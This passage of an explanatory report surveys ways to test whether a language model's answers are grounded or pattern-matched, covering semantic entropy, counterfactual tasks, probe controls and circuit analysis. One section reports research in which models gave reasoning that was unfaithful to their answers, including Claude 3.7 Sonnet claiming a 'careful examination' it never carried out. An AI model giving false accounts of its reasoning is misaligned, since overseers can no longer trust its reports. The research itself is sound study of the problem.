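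semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on.

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked what year "Pricing the Small Museum" came out. Seven answers mean 2017, although some give only the year and others a full sentence, and three mean 2014. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61

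It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if they all differed.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using ten answers per question. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. But the method can group answers incorrectly. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put these in different groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

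Long answers need an additional step. If the model simply rewrites the next sentence of a biography, it may describe the person's family one time and their career the next, which isn't a sign that it made anything up. Farquhar and colleagues therefore test one claim at a time:

1. A language model splits the answer into factual claims.
2. It writes six questions that each claim might answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, with the preceding text of the long answer in the prompt.
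4. The software calculates the semantic entropy of the three answers and the original claim, then averages it over the six questions.

In a test on 150 claims, 45 of them false, from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, the method detected the false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But it needs 18 new answers per claim, and the automatically written questions sometimes don't address the claim's main point. According to *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), too much randomness in the sampling also inflates the entropy, while too little can hide real inconsistencies.

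When a question asks for a single recalled fact, variation across repeated answers is good evidence that the detail is pattern-matched. If the year of a publication changes with the random choice of tokens, no stored fact determines it. Variation is weaker evidence for calculations, because a model that carries digits unreliably might give the museum's total as 8,112 in some answers and 8,012 in others, even though it added the two numbers every time.

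### Errors that a model repeats

An answer can be the same every time and still be pattern-matched. Suppose a model associates Barack Obama with Chicago so strongly that it gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.97 when asked for his birthplace. The chance that ten samples all name Chicago is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. The semantic entropy of these samples is then zero, just as it would be if the model had correctly recalled "Honolulu" ten times. Many of the associated hallucinations that Cheang and colleagues studied probably pass the repeated-sampling test for this reason.

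Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't cover such errors. They designed it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call *confabulations*.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured the difference. They called an error *self-consistent* if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They then tested detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. The ranges below are AUROCs:

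| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with one on another model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy scores low partly because of how these errors are defined. Tan and colleagues selected errors on which every sample agreed, but they didn't require the same agreement for correct answers. Some correct answers therefore vary more across samples than the errors do, which can push the AUROC below 0.5.

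Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between repeated answers, but they repeated the same wrong answer about as often as smaller models, or slightly more often. A consistency check would therefore miss a larger share of the larger models' errors.

A second model helps because it seldom makes the same mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer, then trained a probe on the second model's hidden states. In one test, this probe alone scored 0.87, compared with 0.83 for a probe on the model that wrote the answer. Since the second model didn't write the answer, the improvement must come from better information about the facts.

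*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) likewise recommends using outside evidence to detect confident errors based on wrong knowledge. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) finds that errors a model repeats are also harder to detect from signals recorded while it generates a single answer.

Long answers create another kind of false agreement, because one false claim can lead to others. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured semantic entropy for false claims by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Average entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run. There were also nearly four times as many of these later claims (10,900) as first ones (2,858).

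For example, after a model cites an invented paper by Halvorsen and Lund, it may describe what they found. If every new sample starts from that same reference, the samples may agree on the finding too. Farquhar and colleagues' procedure seems open to this problem because it includes the preceding text in each prompt.

### Changing the rules or the numbers

Researchers can also change a question in a way that should change the answer. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues altered a rule in each of 11 familiar tasks to make what they call *counterfactual tasks*. One asks for sums in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. In decimal, 27 + 62 = 89. In base 9, 7 + 2 gives 0 and carries 1, and 2 + 6 + 1 also gives 0 and carries 1, so the answer is 100. A model that can apply the general procedure for addition should be able to adapt it to base 9, but a model that relies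 on familiar sums may still write 89.

Other tasks used a programming language that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and chess with the starting positions of the knights and bishops swapped. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models understood each new rule. In base 9, for instance, they asked which number comes next (after 18, it is 20).

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. On most altered tasks the models did better than chance, but consistently and substantially worse than on the usual versions. The researchers conclude that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures tied to the usual rules. That conclusion is reasonable, but a drop in performance alone doesn't prove recitation, since a person who understands base 9 would probably also make more mistakes in it than in decimal.

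*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found a similar drop in two small models trained with reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters, fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when the problems included rules that contradicted ordinary facts.

A milder test keeps the rules and changes the details. GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns 100 problems from GSM8K into templates and fills them with new names and numbers. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the test on small open models and set the results beside the original ones:

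| Model | Original study: GSM8K problems | Original study: changed problems | Repeat: GSM8K problems | Repeat: changed problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 86.0% | 82.6% |
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 60.0% | 39.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 42.0% | 30.5% | 36.0% | 27.5% |

Gemma 2's drop shrank from 7.9 percentage points to 3.4 in the repeat. Its scores on different sets of changed problems typically varied by about 3 points, so the smaller drop could easily be due to chance. Phi-2's drop was large both times.

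Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant clauses to the problems, which lowered accuracy by up to 65%, according to *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026). These results are for models from 2024 and earlier, and newer models do better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) started from the same 100 problems and found that new formats and wordings had little effect on stronger models. Distracting text caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, the weak model in the comparison.

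*GSM-SEM* (2026) tested models including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of GPT-5, and found that changing the names and numbers in a problem still lowered accuracy measurably. Also changing the problem's meaning lowered it more. Newer models have since replaced these too. Published variants may also have entered the training text of later models, which would make a high score weaker evidence of a general skill. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* suggests generating new variants for each study to avoid this.

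### From a skill to one answer

Scores over many questions don't show which answers a model recited. In the original study, Gemma 2 solved 87 of the 100 GSM8K problems and about 79 of 100 changed ones. Even if memorization explains the full difference, it accounts for only about eight of the 87 correct answers.

Researchers can apply the test to a single answer by changing the numbers in the question and asking again. If they raise the museum's May figure by 300 and the model's total also rises by 300, the model can evidently add the two figures. But like editing a document to find the source of a claim, this shows only how the model handled the changed case. With a famous problem, the model might have memorized the original answer and still calculate correctly when the numbers change.

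### A question and its reverse

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked a model whether X is larger than Y and, in a separate conversation, whether Y is larger than X. They removed ambiguous questions, so exactly one of the two answers should be "yes". A model that answers "no" to both and gives plausible reasons each time can't be following one stable line of reasoning.

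In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, the model correctly answered "no", because India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered "no", this time arguing that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

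The full test had 4,834 pairs of questions about matters such as locations and the release dates of films. Each model answered every question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 percentage points.
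- The correct answer to the question it did worse on was the opposite of this lean.

These are some of the rates:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

The last figure represents two pairs. The lowest rates are also uncertain because Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs remained ambiguous after filtering, far more than the share that Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro got wrong in this way. Newer models have superseded all of these models, so the rates reflect what was possible in early 2025.

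Claude 3.7 Sonnet had slightly more unfaithful pairs when it could write up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning than when the limit was 1,024. With the lower limit, it often declined to answer for lack of information, while with the higher one it sometimes made up reasons for an answer.

Arcuschin and colleagues interpret the pattern as a hidden preference for "yes" or "no", followed by reasoning that justifies it. Another explanation is that the model recalls different facts for each wording and bases its answer on them. This could account for many of the cases, since in the typical model 52% of the unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts but no change of argument. In another 18%, the model used the same facts but changed its argument, which faulty recall can't explain.

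The test can cast doubt on a correct answer, which a fact-checker can't do. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right that the Ajay River isn't south of the salt flat, and its stated reason was sound. But over 200 samples per question, it answered "no" 99% of the time to that question and 63% of the time to the reverse, where "no" is wrong. So a leaning towards "no" probably contributed to the correct answer. The 36-point difference suggests the geography mattered too. The test can't show how much each contributed to a single "no". It also works only for questions that have a clear opposite.

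Arcuschin and colleagues also found false accounts of reasoning in problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example, which didn't work, and wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every other case. Its final answer was correct, but its written reasoning included no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid.

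### Asking the model where an answer came from

The simplest check is to ask the model how it produced an answer, but its explanation may also be pattern-matched. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described the schoolbook method when asked how it added 36 and 59. Even a correct description can be ungrounded. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can accurately call itself a transformer because it learned to say so in training, without access to its own structure. A grounded report would change if the internal state it describes were different.

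Afendulev and colleagues tested this for reports about sources. Their models answer a factual question after reading one sentence, then state whether the answer came from "context" (the document) or "knowledge" (memory). When asked for the capital of France, for example, a model reports "context" if the document names Paris and "knowledge" if it is about Canada. The researchers considered three ways in which it could produce this report:

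- It checks the document again.
- It judges whether the answer fits what it knows.
- It uses information left over from producing the answer.

To separate these, they edited the model's *KV cache* after the model had answered but before they asked it about the source. The cache stores numbers called keys and values for every token at every layer, and attention uses them when the model processes later text. The same words can have different keys and values depending on what came before them.

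In one experiment, four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters read a document saying that the capital of France was Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then removed the document from the cache or replaced it with an irrelevant one, but none of the models ever changed its report. The models could quote the replacement document, so they had access to it but didn't base their reports on it.

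Next, they took two runs in which the model had answered "Paris", one with a document that named Paris and one without. They copied the cached keys and values for the question and answer from one run into the other, leaving the words and the document unchanged. In every case, the report changed to match the run that the cache came from. Since the answer was identical in both runs, a fresh judgement of it can't fully explain the change. The report depended on information that the model had stored while it was answering.

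The researchers also changed the report by adding a fixed direction to the stored values, much as Zhao and colleagues did to make a model use a reasoning step. In the two smaller models, this reversed 98.9% to 100% of the reports at one strength, while random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. Applying the direction while the model was answering often changed the answer too, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The information behind the report is therefore connected with the choice of source.

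This doesn't establish that the reports are true. The stored information might record that the document contained an answer, rather than that the model used it. This is a serious possibility because copying only the cache for the question, which the model had computed before it wrote any answer, changed 87% to 100% of the reports in the two smaller models. In each larger model, copying this cache changed the report every time in one direction but rarely in the other.

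Afendulev and colleagues kept only the runs in which the model gave both the expected answer and the expected report of its source. If the document named Paris, the expected report was "context", but the model could have recalled "Paris" without using the document. The experiment would have counted that false report as normal. It also used only one wording of the source question and mostly one-sentence documents, so the reports may be less reliable in ordinary use.

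### Training models to explain themselves

If models have some access to their own computation, training might help them describe it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what their features represent, how their internal activity affects the output, and which words of the prompt influenced an answer. They used existing interpretability methods to produce the correct explanations, so they could check the models' descriptions against measurements.

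After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could explain some cases that were not in their training data. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. This suggests the explanations drew partly on information that only the model had. But checking an explanation against an interpretability method is only as reliable as the method. For example, removing a passage may hardly change an answer because the model also knows the fact. A model trained on that measurement would learn to report that the passage had little influence, even if the model had used it.

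*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) tests whether a model's decision and its report about that decision share an internal computation. During training, the models learned to make the decisions long before they could report on them faithfully, and the ability to report then appeared suddenly. A model can therefore be good at a task while still giving an unreliable account of how it does it. The paper also cites a study of judgements about language in which models' apparent advantage at predicting themselves came mostly from similarity between models, so such comparisons need caution.

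In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers instead altered a model's internal state at a chosen position and asked the model whether and where they had altered it, so they knew the correct answer. They also found internal components that affected what the model reported, which is better evidence of a grounded report than accuracy alone.

A model that reports on a finished answer might just be reading its own text. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes a test for this: alter the model's computation, let it finish its task, then remove the task and the answer before asking what happened. If the model can still report the alteration, it can't have inferred it from the text. The same precaution would be useful for the museum answer, since a model that rereads "Halvorsen and Lund" could guess that the reference is invented without any record of having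 invented it.

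## How can anyone check that a label of grounded or pattern-matched is right?

Nobody can directly check such a label for an ordinary answer. Anyone can look up whether Oslo is the capital of Norway, but no outside record shows whether the model recalled the fact or followed an association. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same difficulty for explanations of a model's reasoning. Researchers can't observe the process, so they rely on proxies, and different proxies can lead to different conclusions. The best available check is to create cases where the correct label is known in advance and see whether a method assigns that label.

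### Stand-ins for the missing record

The studies so far have used four main stand-ins for a record of provenance:

| Stand-in | How researchers assign the label | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Look up whether the claim is true | A lucky guess counts as grounded, and a real sum with a slip counts as pattern-matched |
| Invented subjects | Ask about someone who doesn't exist, so there is no fact to recall | A detector learns to recognize unfamiliar names instead of guesses |
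| Edited inputs | Change the document, question or reasoning and see whether the answer follows | The label describes the edited case and may not fit the original |
| Measured causal effect | Disable or replace part of the computation and see whether the answer changes | A backup path hides a real cause, or the damage itself changes the answer |

Labels for answers about invented subjects are reliable. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* counts any specific answer about its made-up subjects as a hallucination, which is reasonable because the model can't have learned anything about them. But a detector tested only on such names, like those in PRISM's heuristic examples, may fail on guesses about famous people, which are the hardest guesses to label.

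*Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) uses prompts edited to contradict a fact the model has learned, and labels each answer by whether it follows the prompt or the model's memory. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* objects that these labels mix up where an answer came from with how the model resolves a conflict. On such prompts, the newer paper's probe scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher in F1 than the older paper's. Better labels may not explain the gain, because the newer probe also combines all the layers and reads a later token.

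A measured causal effect can also mislead. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows this with a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, choosing between two possible capitals for a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Such a difference is the usual evidence that a group of neurons matters.

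Yavuz then replaced the 12 neurons' values with the ones they had on other questions about capitals, and the lead hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question. The model needed their constant signal to answer well, but there was no evidence that they held anything specific to the question, such as a fact about Paris. A researcher who only set the neurons to zero could have concluded that they store the fact.

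### Planting the source

Researchers can avoid some of these mistakes by controlling what a model learns. *DataDignity* (2026) introduces FakeWiki, a collection of 3,537 invented Wikipedia-style articles. The researchers trained existing models further on these articles, asked questions about them, and tested whether various methods could find the article that supported each answer. Because the facts are invented, a model that states one correctly probably learned it from FakeWiki.

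FakeWiki also includes decoys, which cover the same topic but omit the key fact, to catch methods that only match topics or wording. When the researchers disguised their questions, for example as role play, a ranking method trained for this purpose placed the right article in its top ten 13.2 percentage points more often, on average, than the best baseline. This shows that the method is better at finding a supporting document, but not that it can tell a recalled answer from a guess.

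A model can also learn a pattern from an invented fact without learning the fact itself. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes control questions that test for this. Suppose a model is taught that an invented medicine cures an invented disease, "Hoibalbali", and is then asked which disease penicillin cures. If it answers "Hoibalbali", it has linked the word to cures in general rather than to the invented medicine. In the experiments, accuracy on the invented facts rose during training while accuracy on the control questions stayed near its starting level, so the models had mostly tied each fact to its subject.

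Researchers can also choose facts that a model can't guess from a name. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) uses biographies of fictional people and replaces the names of birthplaces, universities and companies with randomly generated words, so a model can't work out a birthplace from how a surname sounds. The biographies of 1,000 of the 2,000 people also contain conflicting facts, so researchers know when two memories compete.

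These three studies add facts to a model after its main training, and facts learned late may leave different traces. *Hubble* (2025) describes models trained from scratch to study memorization. The eight core models cover every combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training text (100 and 500 billion tokens), and training with or without inserted passages. When a method labels an inserted passage as memorized, researchers can check the method by running it on the matching model trained without that passage. Six more models received the insertions only during certain parts of training, so researchers can test whether timing matters.

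Researchers can judge parts of a sentence separately if they build the text from templates. *Facts in Stats* (2025) uses artificial text in which facts appear inside templates. It grades whether the right fact is in the right place and, separately, whether the other words follow the template's statistics. The paper also describes a training stage when a model chooses a word of the right type but hasn't yet learned which word goes with which subject. A correct word at that stage could be luck, so even in this artificial text, a correct fact doesn't prove that the model recalled it.

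In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to answer in two ways. It had to copy a token from the prompt when given one cue, and ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized list of pairs when given another. The researchers first disabled components in six trained models to confirm that the two rules relied on different parts of the network. They then applied a standard method for finding *circuits*, the parts of a network that carry out a task, and it detected the difference. The method thus distinguished copying from the prompt from recalling a memorized answer, though on an artificial task.

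Even controlling the training text isn't enough to tell whether a model used a stated fact or a pattern when both lead to the same answer. Wang and colleagues, for example, made surnames predict birth cities. If a person's stated birth city matches the one their surname predicts, the model could have used the fact, the pattern or both. Researchers can label the answer with more confidence when the fact and the pattern point to different cities. *SynthWorlds* (2025) instead compares a model's performance on two sets of documents with the same structure, one about real things and the other with the names changed. The gap shows how much familiar facts help the model overall, but not how it produced any one answer.

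### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

A probe can score well because it has memorized its training examples, even if the hidden states reveal little about the property that interests the researcher. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. Their main task was to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Museum" might always count as a verb, for example. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing which word has which one. They then calculated

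selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Two probes of ELMo, a language model from 2018, gave these results:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes score about equally well on the real task, but the neural network could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its high score is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the other probe's. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

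A similar control for a provenance probe would randomly label each name "grounded" or "pattern-matched". The probe could then beat chance only on names from its training data, so keeping training and test names separate also limits memorization. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* similarly never uses the same Wikipedia article for both training and testing.

Neither precaution catches a probe that relies on a shortcut, such as whether a name has already appeared in the prompt. Such a probe can do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it will seem highly selective.

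A control has to match the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether a hidden state copied from written reasoning will help a model recover the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only position. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had detected more than position.

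*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks, that hidden states can't contain the information needed for a random task. It reports a probing method that reached 74% on random parts of speech, although other tests suggested that the method learned little by itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the hidden states, which also accounts for how hard the labels are to extract. Researchers still need to rule out shortcuts with either approach.

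### What a random network reveals

Another control is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that didn't correct for the number of comparisons found what looked like responses to the people's emotions. The paper collects similar false findings from probes, sparse autoencoders and causal methods applied to random networks.

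To guard against them, it compares the trained model with B random versions:

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random versions, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. The researchers tried this on BERT, an older language model from Google, using probes that judged whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. The words of a review reveal a lot about its tone, and random layers preserve enough of that information for a probe to use.

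The test can also support a finding. In Pythia-160m, a small model, probes predicted the locations of places from their names. In the last layers, the probes did clearly better on the trained model than on versions with random layers. Much of the information was already in the representations of the words, but the trained layers had added some.

For provenance, this comparison would show how much of a probe's success comes from the wording alone, but not that the model uses the information behind the rest of that success. *Position* (2026) raises the same concern about random networks and argues that an explanation should also predict behaviour in new cases where the proposed mechanism still applies but known shortcuts don't.

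### Several explanations for one answer

Even when a causal method identifies parts of a network that reproduce an answer, more than one explanation may remain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit.

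The network contained 85 circuits that gave the right output every time. On average, each had 535.8 valid interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500. A search in the other direction, which started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for them in the network, found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but fewer than 2% of the networks of different sizes had exactly one match for an algorithm. The problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

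All 85 XOR circuits compute the output from the same two inputs, so the output is grounded whichever circuit a researcher chooses. The label is in doubt only if different explanations trace the output to different sources, for example one to a document and another to memory.

Later papers disagree about how different such circuits are. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different connections but seemed to do the same computation. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by the circuits kept at least 99% of their performance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, reports that its circuits were not interchangeable when the researchers varied seven choices in the analysis. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*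 (2026) argues that explanations at different levels of detail needn't be unique, and instead examines when two of them are equivalent.

More varied interventions can sometimes distinguish between explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Switching off either one alone doesn't change the output, so "A alone", "B alone" and "both" all fit. But if a researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which rules out "B alone". The same test on B rules out "A alone". In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which intervention will tell the explanations apart.

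Yavuz found signs of such duplication in models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. One question led from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. Copying the values of 12 neurons from a question about the main character made the models prefer "Simba". In 28 question chains where this kind of copying shifted the model's preference, Yavuz looked for two separate subsets of the 12 neurons that could each cause the shift. Yavuz found them in 13 of the 15 chains where the model was less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. The link with confidence is tentative because Yavuz chose the cutoff between less and more confident after seeing some of the results.

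Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control a model. That is reasonable for correcting an error, but someone who wants to know whether a claim came from a document needs the explanations to agree on whether it did.

### When pattern-matched claims are rare

Even with perfect labels, more than half of a detector's flags can be wrong. Suppose 5 of an answer's 50 claims are pattern-matched, and a detector catches 80% of pattern-matched claims but wrongly flags 10% of grounded ones. On average, it will correctly flag 0.8 × 5 = 4 claims and wrongly flag 0.1 × 45 = 4.5.

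The balance is worse if only one claim is pattern-matched:

| Average per answer of 50 claims | 5 pattern-matched | 1 pattern-matched |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 4 | 0.8 |
| False flags | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 14% |
| Pattern-matched claims missed | 1 | 0.2 |

Both columns use the same detector and differ only in the number of pattern-matched claims. For half its flags to be correct in the second column, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 1.6% of grounded claims. Even without that improvement, it would save work, since a reader who checked about six flagged claims instead of all 50 would find the pattern-matched one 80% of the time.

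Labelling errors also distort a detector's measured catch rate more when the property is rare. Suppose someone tests this detector on the answer with 5 pattern-matched claims, but the labels wrongly mark 5 of the 45 grounded claims as pattern-matched. If the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the labelling mistakes, it will flag on average 4 of the 5 real cases and 0.5 of the 5 mislabelled ones. Its measured catch rate will be 4.5 out of 10, or 45%, instead of 80%.
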